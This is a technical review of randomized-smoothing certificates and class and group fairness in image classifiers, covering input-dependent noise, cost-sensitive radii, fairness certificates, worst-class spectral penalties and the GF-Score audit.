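Their evidence is better for a test in which anyone's label could be wrong. At 0.4% wrong labels, the method certified 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. The tree's question separated the labels less cleanly for Black people than for White women, and when Meyer and colleagues altered the data at random, they found more predictions that changed for Black people than for White people. How cleanly the data separate would also affect vote shares under smoothing, but these percentages cannot be compared with certified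 accuracy on photographs.

### No certified radii by group in 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report smoothing certificates by skin tone, sex or clinical site. Researchers have mostly studied certificates and groups of people separately. Later work developed certificates for group fairness, but these bound a different quantity. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) breaks down a certified robustness score by class, not by group.

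Three medical studies measure robustness, but none reports it separately for each group of patients. In *SkinGuardian*, Kumar and Dalwai report a skin cancer classifier's calibration separately for light and dark skin, but its accuracy under attack only for all patients together. *CAMEO* (2026), which aims at fair diagnosis across skin tones, also gives accuracy under attack only for its whole test set of 342 images. The accuracy of the model that did best on clean images fell from 85% to 9% under a small perturbation, but the overall figure does not show whether it fell more for one skin tone than another. In a benchmark of retinal images, *FOCUS* (2026) measures how performance changes with image quality, but not within each age or sex group, to avoid very small samples.

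Other studies do report robustness by group, but they measure it against attacks. *FIDA* (2026) planted hidden triggers in face recognition models and found that the attack's success varied across the five race groups in UTKFace. *FairSAM* (2025) notes that most work on fairness and robustness concerns attacks, and that few methods address ordinary image corruption.

Small samples make it hard to measure certified accuracy by group. With 10 images, the smallest group size that *FOCUS* normally accepts, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Reducing that to 2.5 points takes 400 images. Computing time is less of a problem. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify a large image in 2019, and at that rate all 4,742 UTKFace test images would take about six days on one graphics card.

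## Certificates fitted to the input, to costly errors and to groups, 2021 to 2025

A single noise level suits some classes better than others. When Mohapatra and colleagues raised σ from 0.12 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 45 points for cats and by 35 points on average. Lowering σ preserves accuracy on cats but reduces the largest radius that can be certified, which is about 3.8σ. Some researchers have tried to avoid this trade-off by varying the noise from input to input. Others kept the noise fixed and certified only against errors that do serious harm. Other methods certify fairness itself, which is different from equal certified radii.

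### Why the noise cannot simply follow the class

The obvious remedy, giving cats less noise than ships, requires knowing the true class of a new image, which the classifier doesn't. Setting σ from the test labels would give the classifier part of the answer. Setting it from a preliminary guess at the class avoids this, but an attacker can then change the noise by changing the guess, which the 2019 certificate does not cover.

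The certificate compares the vote shares of two neighbouring inputs under noise of the same size. In high dimensions, even a small difference in noise size matters. For a CIFAR-10 image, about 95% of the noise at σ = 0.5 has a length between 27.0 and 28.4, while at σ = 0.475 the range is 25.7 to 27.0. Suppose the base classifier labels inputs more than 27 away from the image "cat" and closer ones "dog". At σ = 0.5, "cat" gets about 98% of the votes and the formula gives a radius of about 1. At σ = 0.475, "dog" gets about 98%. A neighbouring image smoothed with 5% less noise can therefore get a different label, even if the two images look identical.

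Several early methods overlooked this and searched for the σ that gave each test image the largest radius, then applied the standard formula. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in the plane. Their base classifier outputs class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At (50, 0), raising σ keeps increasing the radius. At σ = 20, class 0 has a vote share of about 0.99994 and the formula gives a radius of 77. The certificate is false because the origin is only 50 away, and a search at the origin that starts from σ = 0.25 moves to even lower noise and returns class 1.

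Alfarra and colleagues, who had proposed one of these methods, later repaired it by storing every certified test image and forcing later answers to agree with those for the stored images. The answers then depend on the order in which images arrive, and two devices that have processed different images can issue contradictory certificates. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) still warns that methods that let the noise change with the perturbation can issue unsound certificates.

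### The limit that dimension sets

Súkeník and colleagues worked out how similar the noise at neighbouring inputs has to be. Suppose an input with N dimensions uses noise σ₀ and has a vote share of pA, and a neighbour uses less noise, σ₁. The worst region for the rival class is now a ball, where the 2019 proof had one side of a flat boundary. (If σ₁ is larger than σ₀, the worst region is everything outside a ball.) No certificate can cover the neighbour, however close it is, if

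ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 ln(1 − pA)/N.

The right-hand side approaches zero as N grows, so the permitted difference between σ₁ and σ₀ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Below these values of σ₁/σ₀, certification is impossible:

| Vote share | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

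The exact limits are slightly stricter. For CIFAR-10 and a vote share of 0.999, the limit is about 0.961 rather than 0.953.

A valid certificate is still possible if σ changes slowly enough. Let r be the most that ln σ can change per unit of distance. The certified radius is then the largest R at which the rival class cannot reach half of the votes, even if the neighbour's noise is as low as σ₀e^(−rR) or as high as σ₀e^(rR). For large N this is roughly

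R ≈ Φ⁻¹(pA) / √(1/σ₀² + 2Nr²).

With r = 0, this is the usual formula. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ₀ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.999, the radius is 1.55 under constant noise, 1.44 at r = 0.01 and about 0.7 at r = 0.05. For an ImageNet image, r = 0.01 reduces the radius to about 0.5. The reduction is smaller at low noise levels, where 1/σ₀² outweighs the other term.

### A slowly varying noise level and its effect on classes

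The rule that Súkeník and colleagues tested sets

σ(x) = σ_b exp(r(D(x) − m)),

where σ_b is a base noise level, D(x) the average distance from x to its k nearest training images, and m a constant. They expected images in crowded regions to lie closer to a decision boundary, so these images get less noise.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used r = 0.01, k = 20 and m = 5. An image whose nearest neighbours are at distance 5 gets noise σ_b, and one whose neighbours are at distance 15 gets 1.105σ_b. Such small differences in noise are unlikely to change the class gap much, since in the 2020 measurements it took an eightfold increase in σ to double the gap.

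The spread between classes is the standard deviation of the ten class accuracies. The table gives it in percentage points, averaged over eight runs. The middle row uses constant noise raised by about 5% to match the average of σ(x).

| Noise | Base level 0.12 | Base level 0.25 | Base level 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7.6 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| Constant, raised by about 5% | 7.6 | 10.1 | 12.3 |
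| Varying with the input | 7.6 | 9.9 | 12.0 |

The varying noise made no clear difference to the spread and gave no higher overall certified accuracy than the raised constant level. On networks trained by Cohen and colleagues, the spread rose from 13.1 to 14.2 points at a base level of 0.50, although the higher average noise may explain the increase.

Distance between pixel values may also be a poor guide to which images need less noise. Photographs with plain backgrounds, such as ships on water, tend to be close together by this measure, so the rule could give the least noise to classes that already do well. Súkeník and colleagues suspect that pixel distances don't match differences in content. They got better results on an artificial dataset designed to suit the rule, in which one class occupies a narrow cone. Accuracy on it rose from 94.3% to 96.0% in two dimensions and from 71.3% to 72.6%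 in 180 dimensions, but stayed at 62.3% in 400.

Varying the noise during training looked more promising. Training with r = 0.04 lowered accuracy somewhat but reduced the spread from 8.4 to 6.8 points at a base noise level of 0.12, from 10.7 to 8.1 at 0.25, and from 15.3 to 11.7 at 0.50. With r = 0.1, the spread at 0.50 rose to 23.0 points. But r = 0.04 raises the average training noise by roughly a fifth, and Súkeník and colleagues did not compare it with constant noise at that higher level. They did make this comparison for r = 0.01, and constant noise did at least as well. These figures measure smoothed accuracy, so they don't show whether certified radii became more equal.

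### Noise that stays constant within the certified radius

Noise levels can differ much more between inputs if they stay constant around each one. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the standard certificate remains valid if σ does not change within the certified radius. Inside that radius, the classifier is identical to an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed σ, so the 2022 limit doesn't apply.

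The method has two stages. A smoothed network picks a noise level of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for the input, and smoothing certifies a radius within which this choice stays the same. A second smoothed network then classifies the image at the chosen level, and its label is certified within a second radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. For example, if the noise level is certified up to 0.7 and the label up to 1.2, the final radius is 0.7. Each stage gets half of the permitted failure probability.

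The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first three rows use an off-the-shelf classifier, while the last uses one fine-tuned for the method.

| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Chosen for each input | 70.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

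Choosing the noise for each input gives usable results at every radius, but a fixed σ = 0.5 does better at the first three. Jeong and Shin's cascade of noise levels, the strongest earlier method of this kind, reached 39.2% at radius 0.5. Certification takes about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing.

Sun and colleagues report their main results as averages over all classes. Their method could raise accuracy for cats by assigning most of them σ = 0.25, but with the 10,000 noisy copies per stage used in these tests, their radii could not then exceed about 0.8, so the gap in accuracy would become a gap in radius. The network that picks the noise level is also smoothed with heavy noise, so its choice may be less stable for some classes than for others. Its training data leave out images that get no certified radius at any of the three noise levels, and if many of these are cats, it learns less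 about cats.

### Certifying only against costly errors

Another approach keeps σ fixed and accounts for how harmful each error is. Mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one, for example, is usually worse than the reverse. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, express these differences in a cost matrix, whose entry C_jk is the harm done when an input of class j gets the label k, with zero for a harmless error.

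For an input with true class y, let p_costly be the largest vote share of any class k with C_yk above zero. If the smoothed classifier labels the input correctly, the cost-sensitive radius is

R_cost = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(p_costly)).

The cost-sensitive radius changes the 2019 formula only by replacing the runner-up with the costly class that has the largest vote share. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the correct class gets 0.60 of the votes, a harmless runner-up gets 0.35 and the only costly class gets 0.02. The ordinary radius is then 0.16 and the cost-sensitive radius is 0.58.

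Between these two distances, an attacker may be able to change the label to the runner-up, but not to the costly class. At a distance of 0.58, the correct class keeps only 18% of the votes in the worst case. The costly class then has at most 18%, so it still cannot win outright.

The cost-sensitive radius, R_cost, is never smaller than the ordinary one. The two are equal if every wrong label is costly, and therefore whenever there are only two classes. Computing R_cost requires the true label, because that determines which errors are costly. It can therefore be computed on a labelled test set but not for a new, unlabelled image. For such an image, a user can still calculate the radius within which the current label is safe from changing to one particular other label.

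The certification algorithm samples noisy copies of the input as ordinary smoothing does, but uses them to compute both the ordinary and the cost-sensitive radius. For the cost-sensitive radius, it computes a lower confidence bound on the winning class's share and an upper bound on each costly class's share, and takes the highest upper bound as p_costly. To keep the total failure probability at α, it assigns α/2 to the winning class's bound and divides the other α/2 equally among the costly classes' bounds.

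The algorithm returns the larger radius, or abstains if neither is above zero. Each radius is wrong with a probability of at most α, but the larger of the two can be wrong with a probability of up to 1.5α. The ordinary radius is occasionally larger because it needs only one confidence bound. For cats on CIFAR-10, it was larger for 22% of images when all nine other classes were costly and for 0.9% when only one was.

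### Training against costly errors

The new radius can be computed for any existing smoothed classifier, but Xin and colleagues also change the training. Their simplest variant trains with Gaussian noise and gives extra weight to the sensitive classes, those with at least one costly error. Their main method, Margin-CS, adds terms to the loss that penalise small radii. Like noise training, it replaces votes with softmax outputs, which it averages over noisy copies of the input.

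The penalty applies only while an image's radius lies between zero and a threshold. In the main CIFAR-10 setting, the threshold is 4 for ordinary images and 16 for sensitive ones, so training keeps enlarging the radii of sensitive images for longer. For sensitive images, the penalty also multiplies each costly error by its entry in the cost matrix. Only the usual cross-entropy term applies to misclassified images.

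The table compares Margin-CS with plain noise training at σ = 0.5. "Protected" is the share of sensitive test images with a correct label and a cost-sensitive radius above 0.5. Overall accuracy is smoothed accuracy on all test images.

| Dataset | Costly error | Accuracy, noise training | Accuracy, Margin-CS | Protected, noise training | Protected, Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cat as anything else | 65.4% | 67.5% | 22.3% | 54.8% |
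| CIFAR-10 | Cat as dog | 65.4% | 67.3% | 50.4% | 92.4% |
| Imagenette | Petrol pump as anything else | 80.3% | 79.6% | 64.6% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet | Street sign as anything else | 58.4% | 53.4% | 58.0% | 84.0% |
| HAM10k | Malignant as benign | 82.9% | 83.2% | 11.8% | 34.4% |

Imagenette contains ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, and HAM10k contains about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. When every wrong label is costly, a class's protected share is its certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Margin-CS more than doubled this accuracy for cats.

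Much of this gain comes from giving cats more weight, since plain noise training with extra weight on cats already reached 50.6%. Xin and colleagues set the weight to only 1.1, but their formula averages the loss separately over cats and over all other images. Taken literally, it gives each cat about ten times the weight of any other image.

Overall accuracy held up on the smaller datasets but fell by 5 points on ImageNet. The size of the ImageNet gain is also uncertain, because the validation set has only 50 images of street signs. The loss of accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty. As Xin and colleagues raised the penalty on CIFAR-10 in six steps, the protected share of cats rose from 22% to 81% while overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

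### The skin lesion test

For HAM10k, Xin and colleagues grouped the lesions into benign and malignant and assigned a missed malignant lesion ten times the cost of a false alarm. With only two classes, the cost-sensitive radius equals the ordinary one, so all of the improvement comes from training.

Overall accuracy is almost useless here. The reported precision and recall imply that about 17% of the test lesions are malignant, so a classifier that called every lesion benign would be right about 83% of the time, about as often as either method in the table. The methods differ in recall, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier detects, which rose from 15.0% under noise training to 41.3%. Precision, the share of lesions called malignant that were malignant, was almost the same, at 52% compared with 51% under noise training.

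This is a large improvement, but the classifier still misses 59% of malignant lesions before any attack. The certificate does not protect those lesions because it counts only correct labels. Xin and colleagues did not break the results down by patient group, so the overall improvement could hide a difference by skin tone or age.

### Who bears the errors

The method takes the cost matrix as given, so whoever builds or deploys the classifier has to choose it. For the standard image datasets, Xin and colleagues mostly picked classes with high error rates. They chose the ratio of ten to one for skin lesions to reflect the danger of a missed cancer, without deriving it from medical outcomes. Doctors, patients and insurers might well choose different ratios. The matrix also refers only to labels, so it cannot give more weight to errors on a particular group of patients.

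Protecting one class can move its errors to another. Xin and colleagues compared Margin-CS, with cats as the sensitive class, with MACER, the earlier method for enlarging radii:

| Error before any attack | MACER | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|
| Cats with any wrong label | 40.1% | 11.1% |
| Dogs labelled "cat" | 13.6% | 44.3% |
| Dogs with another wrong label | 17.4% | 9.2% |
| Dogs with any wrong label | 31.0% | 53.5% |

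The average error for the two classes fell from 36% to 32%, but dogs then had a higher error than cats had before. Errors under attack shifted in the same direction. Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable because their cost matrix assigns no cost to errors on dogs, but they suggest more balanced training as future work. Methods that target the worst class have to track every class at once.

A larger cost-sensitive radius does not imply more equal treatment either. Take two images from different classes, both with the vote shares 0.60, 0.35 and 0.02 from the example above. If the only costly error for the first image is the class with share 0.02, its radius is 0.58. If every error is costly for the second, its radius is 0.16, and the gap comes entirely from the cost matrix. A developer could also make two classes' radii look equal by declaring more errors harmless for the weaker class,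 without changing any prediction. A comparison between classes therefore needs the ordinary radius as well.

### Certificates of fairness

Other certificates concern fairness directly, but their guarantees have little to do with the certified radius. A classifier can make the same number of errors in two groups and still be less robust for one of them. Nanda and colleagues looked for this disparity, called robustness bias, in images of faces.

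*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper bound on a model's average loss when the population changes. The bound holds for every population that lies within a chosen distance of the training data and has equal base rates, meaning that every group has the same share of members with each true label. In a restricted version, only the proportions of groups and labels can change, while in the general version the people within each group can change too. The method gives no certificate if no population with equal base rates lies within the chosen distance.

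Suppose a model errs on 5% of group A and 25% of group B, whatever the true label, and the groups have equal sizes and base rates. The average error is 15%. If the permitted distance lets the mix shift from 50:50 to 40:60, the worst average error is 17%. Kang and colleagues measure such shifts by Hellinger distance, which is about 0.07 here. The certificate correctly limits the average error to 17%, but members of group B still face an error of 25%.

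A stronger result follows if the bound holds separately for every combination of group and true label. If a yes-or-no prediction has an error of at most ε in each combination, the share of people who get a "yes" differs between groups by at most ε, which is approximate demographic parity. The same limit applies among people with the same true label, which is approximate equalized odds. Both results concern predictions on unaltered inputs, so they can hold even if every member of one group has a certified radius close to zero.

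Kang and colleagues bounded ordinary prediction losses, but their framework could in principle be applied to certificates because it accepts any non-negative loss. The loss could be 1 for each person whose prediction is wrong or has a certified radius below r, and 0 for everyone else. A bound on this loss for each group would then limit the gap in certified accuracy between groups at that radius.

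*Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing* (2022) adds Gaussian noise to the model's parameters, whereas randomized smoothing adds it to the inputs. The method trains a smoothed classifier for each group and averages the classifiers' parameters. Its guarantee limits unfairness between groups on any data the model is later given. Parameter noise does not certify how far a particular image can change before its predicted label changes, so this guarantee does not imply equal certified radii either.

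Certificates of individual fairness are the closest to robustness certificates. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results, for example two job applicants who differ only in sex. A certificate for one applicant covers everyone the developer defines as similar, much as a certified radius covers all images within a given distance. If that definition ignores pixel noise, the certificate does not protect against an altered photograph. Even if similarity means an L2 distance of at most 0.3, and everyone gets a certificate, this only guarantees that each radius is at least 0.3. One group's average radius could still be 0.35 and another's 1.5.

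## Training for the worst-off class, 2025

Training a smoothed classifier to protect one chosen class can shift errors onto a similar class, as Xin and colleagues found with cats and dogs. In March 2025, Jin and colleagues proposed a way to help whichever class performs worst. They compute a single number from the full confusion matrix and add it to the training loss as a penalty.

### The bound on worst-class error

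Each off-diagonal entry C_ij of the matrix C is the share of class j's images that the smoothed classifier labels as class i. The diagonal entries are zero, so the largest column sum is the worst-class error.

Training can only reduce errors on the training images, so Jin and colleagues derive a generalisation bound, which limits the error on new images. In outline, with high probability,

worst-class error on new images ≤ μλ + T.

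The paper calls λ the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix on the training images. μ is a constant that depends on the number of classes, and T depends on the network's weights and the training data. The paper's method is designed to reduce λ.

A companion study gives a similar bound for adversarial training. In it, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, show that T is of the order

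√(K(Φ + ln(nm/δ)) / ((m − 8K)γ²)).

K is the number of classes, m the number of training images in the smallest class, n the number of layers and δ the probability that the bound fails. Φ grows with the network's size and weights. An image counts as a training error unless the correct label's score exceeds every other label's score by more than the margin γ.

This bound is too loose to guarantee any error rate. For a network with ten layers of 100 units trained on CIFAR-10, T exceeds 20 even with the most favourable weights and margin, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, m − 8K is negative and the bound does not apply.

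*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) derives a related bound for overall error. It requires that, at least half of the time, noise in the weights and the input changes the network's outputs by less than γ/8 for every input. This condition is hard to meet under smoothing, because noise strong enough to certify useful radii often changes the label. A larger γ makes the condition easier to meet, but then more training images count as errors. These bounds give a reason to try the penalty, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

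### Eigenvalues and singular values

Jin and colleagues treat the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix as equal to its spectral norm, or largest singular value. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without turning it, while the largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The two are equal for symmetric matrices with no negative entries, but confusion matrices are rarely symmetric.

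Suppose a classifier with two classes labels half of all cats "dog" but never labels a dog "cat". The only non-zero entry in the matrix is 0.5, off the diagonal, so both eigenvalues are zero even though the worst class has an error rate of 50%. The largest singular value is 0.5, which matches that error rate.

More generally, the largest eigenvalue of a confusion matrix is a lower bound on the worst-class error, which the method is supposed to reduce, so lowering the eigenvalue need not help the worst class. The mistake does not affect the training, because the algorithm uses the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm. Jin, Wu and colleagues state their bound in terms of this norm too.

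The singular value does limit the worst-class error from above, but only after multiplication by a constant that can be as large as √K, or about 3.2 for ten classes. To argue that the constant is close to one in practice, both studies rely on simulations with random matrices. In a million random ten-class matrices, Jin, Wu and colleagues found an average of 1.06 and a maximum of 1.16. Real confusion matrices can look very different:

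| Errors among ten classes | Worst-class error | Largest eigenvalue | Largest singular value | Constant needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every class mislabelled, evenly over the other labels | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Half of cats called "dog", no other errors | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Half of cats mislabelled, evenly over the other labels, no other errors | 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| Half of every other class called "dog", dogs always right | 50% | 0 | 1.50 | 0.3 |

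Random matrices resemble the first row, where all classes have similar errors. In the third row, a single class does badly and its errors are spread out. The singular value is then only a third of the worst-class error, so the penalty is weak even though the disparity is extreme.

The penalty in the fourth row is three times that in the first, although the worst-class error is the same. The penalty therefore also discourages a network from giving many classes the same wrong label. This could be useful in smoothing, because networks' predictions tend to concentrate on a few labels when the noise is strong.

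### From the matrix to the training loss

To build the matrix, the algorithm takes a vote over 100 noisy copies of each image. It then computes the matrix's largest singular value and the corresponding singular vectors, u and v. If C_ij rises slightly, the singular value rises by u_i v_j times as much. The algorithm uses this product as the weight of the confusion "class j labelled as class i". The weight tends to be large when many images of class j are misclassified and many images are wrongly labelled i.

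With two classes, the largest singular value is the larger of the two error rates. If the classifier calls 40% of cats "dog" and 20% of dogs "cat", the first confusion has weight 1 and the second has weight 0. The penalty favours cats until the two error rates are equal, even if more dogs are misclassified as a result.

An error count changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot reduce it directly, and Jin and colleagues replace it with a differentiable measure. In the version for adversarial training, this is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output and the true label, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. When γ is zero, only misclassified images contribute. The published formula takes the divergence in an order that would usually make it infinite, while the opposite order gives the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In effect, the penalty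 gives extra weight to certain errors based on pairs of classes rather than single classes.

A hundred copies give only a rough estimate of the vote. If the true label has a vote share of 0.55 against a single rival, it loses a 100-copy vote about 13% of the time. But even with 100 copies per image, estimating the matrix on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 5 million runs of the network.

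The matrix also leaves out certified radii. An image whose true label has a vote share of 0.60 counts as correct, but certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires a share of 0.84. Without a margin, the penalty does nothing for such an image. The method therefore targets smoothed accuracy by class and can improve certified accuracy at positive radii only indirectly.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Jin and colleagues compared their method with plain Gaussian noise training. The table gives certified accuracy.

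| Noise level and radius | All classes, noise training | All classes, with penalty | Worst class, noise training | Worst class, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, radius 0.25 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 32% | 42% |
| σ = 0.5, radius 0.5 | 41.4% | 41.2% | 14% | 20% |

At radius 1.0, the worst class stayed between 2% and 4%.

In 2020, Mohapatra and colleagues measured a smoothed accuracy of 64% overall and 42% in the worst class for noise training at σ = 0.5. The 2025 figures for noise training, which also require a certified radius of 0.5, are about a third lower overall, at 41%, and two thirds lower in the worst class, at 14%. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained different networks, but it suggests that the worst class has smaller radii as well as more errors, which the 2020 results could not show.

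The improvement in the worst class is less certain than it appears in the table, because the test used only 50 images per class. One image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. The number of certified images in the worst class rose from 7 to 10 at σ = 0.5 and from 16 to 21 at σ = 0.25. Many of the other reported gains are only one or two images.

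Both methods classified the same images, so the comparison is more precise than one between separate samples. In the most favourable case, the same class was worst under both methods and none of its images lost a certificate. Even then, if gains and losses were equally likely, three changes would all go in the same direction one time in four, and five changes one time in sixteen.

Worst-class accuracy also varies between training runs. Mohapatra and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points at both of these noise levels, not much less than the six-point gain at σ = 0.5. Because of this variation, *DAFA* (2024), a study of class fairness in adversarial training, trained every model three times and averaged results over the last five passes through the data. A similar test of the smoothing penalty would need several training runs and more of CIFAR-10's 1,000 test images per class.

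### Fairness methods from adversarial training

Researchers had already developed many ways to help the worst class under adversarial training. Jin and colleagues adapted four of these methods to smoothing for comparison.

Most methods in this literature change the weight a class gets in training or the strength of the attack on its images. Xu and colleagues start from a trained network and test each class on held-out images. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set amount, they give its errors more weight ("reweight") or use a stronger attack on its training images ("remargin"). *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes CFA as training from scratch and adjusting the attack and regularisation for each class according to its accuracy on held-out images. FAAL, the method of *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), trains against the least favourable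 mix of classes. DAFA changes the weights and attack strengths to shift robustness between similar classes.

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, treat training as a repeated game. After each round, class k gets a weight proportional to

exp(η(L_k1 + L_k2 + … + L_kt)),

where L_ks is the class's loss on held-out images in round s and η controls how quickly the weights change. A class that keeps doing badly gains weight quickly. The average over all classes takes part in the game as an additional "class", so that training does not neglect it.

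Reweighting is easy to apply to smoothing because noise training also has a loss for each image. Remargining is harder to apply because noise training involves no attack. The nearest equivalent would be a different noise level for each class, but the network could then learn to infer the class from the amount of noise.

This could matter because, in experiments by Xu and colleagues, reweighting alone did little for images that the network labelled correctly until they were attacked. Giving these attack-induced errors more weight for the class "deer" reduced them but increased ordinary errors on deer. Using a stronger attack during training reduced attack-induced errors without increasing ordinary ones. Combining both techniques lowered the worst-class error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%, while the average error on clean images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

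Jin, Wu and colleagues argue that reweighting has a more basic weakness. The class that does worst on the training images may not do worst on the test images, and reweighting can make the class rankings on the two sets diverge further. Their own penalty also uses training errors, but they found that the two rankings agreed more closely with it.

Its advantage in accuracy is small, however. They started from a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, and fine-tuned it in several ways. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

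| Fine-tuning | All classes | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 23.2% | 77.1% |
| Reweight and remargin | 50.0% | 35.4% | 75.7% |
| FAAL | 52.5% | 35.4% | 77.5% |
| Spectral penalty | 53.5% | 36.3% | 78.5% |

All three methods raised accuracy on the worst class by 12 to 13 points. The penalty's lead of 0.9 points over the other two is smaller than the standard error of 1.5 points for a class of 1,000 images. When training started from a stronger network, FAAL and the penalty both reached 37.0%. There is therefore good evidence that the penalty helps the worst class under adversarial training, but little evidence that it helps more than reweighting. The smoothing tests used 50 images per class, which is much too few to determine whether it does.

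### Which classes pay

Some classes lost accuracy in the smoothing results even though overall accuracy was stable. Each of the ten classes had 50 images, so the overall figures at σ = 0.5 correspond to 207 certified images before and 206 after. The class that had been worst gained at least three images, because every class ended with at least ten. The other nine classes together must have lost at least four of their 200. At σ = 0.25, the total stayed at 300 and the other nine lost at least five of their 284.

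These losses are small if spread evenly over nine classes, but they may not be. If the gain for cats came from moving the decision boundary between cats and dogs, most of the loss would fall on dogs. A worst-class penalty allows this as long as dogs do not become the worst class.

This limit may explain why the gain was modest. When Xin and colleagues simply gave cats more weight in noise training, certified accuracy on cats at the same noise level and radius rose from 22% to 51%, but they had declared errors on dogs harmless. A method that has to protect the worst class cannot accept large losses on a similar class.

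Results from ordinary training, without attacks or smoothing, show more clearly who pays. Jin, Wu and colleagues divided the classes of two datasets into easy, medium and hard groups and measured accuracy with and without their penalty:

| Dataset | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 93.1% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet | With penalty | 91.5% | 79.6% | 62.3% | 77.8% |
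| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 92.2% | 83.2% | 70.1% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | With penalty | 91.3% | 83.0% | 71.2% | 81.8% |

On ImageNet, the easy and medium classes each lost about 1.5 points and the hard ones gained about 3. These figures are fairly precise because each group contains many classes. The pattern was less consistent under adversarial training, where the best class gained 1.4 points when fine-tuning started from the TRADES network but lost 0.7 points when it started from the stronger one.

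Li and Liu showed that giving the worst class more weight does not always protect it better. Raising the weight of the worst CIFAR-10 class from 0.05 to 0.15 increased its accuracy under attack by 23.1% and lowered average accuracy by only 0.09%. Raising it further, to 0.25, reduced both. Equal weights would be 0.10, so part of the first gain came from correcting a setting that underweighted the class.

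They rank methods by the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. For the smoothing results at σ = 0.5, this gives 6/14 − 0.2/41.4, or about 0.42. The measure works poorly when the worst class starts near zero. At radius 1.0, a rise from 2% to 4% with no loss in the average would score 1.0, although it amounts to only one more image out of 50.

### Tiny-ImageNet and later work

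Both studies also used Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Worst-class figures are even harder to interpret there, because the lowest of 200 noisy measurements will be low partly by chance. If every class had a true accuracy of 30%, the lowest accuracy measured on 50 images per class would typically be around 14%.

The network that Jin, Wu and colleagues started from had an average accuracy of 31.3% under attack and a worst-class accuracy of 0%. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a zero at that average, so some classes really were much weaker than others. With the penalty, the worst class reached 2% or 4%, depending on the margin, which means that every class had at least one or two correct answers out of 50. How much of an improvement this is depends on how many classes started at zero.

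Nobody appears to have replicated the smoothing results or published another method that trains directly for worst-class certified accuracy under smoothing. Jin, Yi and Huang returned to overall certified robustness, penalizing the network's weights instead of its confusion matrix. Work on class fairness has continued mainly in adversarial training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) is one example, and Shah and colleagues list several more in their 2026 paper on GF-Score, which measures class differences in the robustness of existing models. They point out that these methods all change how a model is trained and that none can check a model already in use.

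## Auditing certified robustness class by class, 2026

In April 2026, Shah and colleagues proposed the GF-Score, which checks finished models by computing an existing measure of average robustness, the GREAT Score, separately for each class. They applied it to 22 image classifiers built to resist attacks and concluded that more robust models tend to have larger gaps between classes. None of these models is a smoothed classifier, and the score is not a smoothing certificate.

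### What the GREAT Score measures

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, set out to rank models without attacking them. For an image x with true label y, they compare the network's confidence in y with its confidence in the strongest rival:

g(x) = √(π/2) × max(f_y(x) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x), 0).

The confidences f_k lie between 0 and 1, so g lies between 0 and about 1.25. An image with confidence 0.7 in the correct class and 0.2 in the runner-up scores 0.63, and a misclassified image scores zero. The GREAT Score is the mean of g over images from a generative model, which approximates the unknown distribution of real images.

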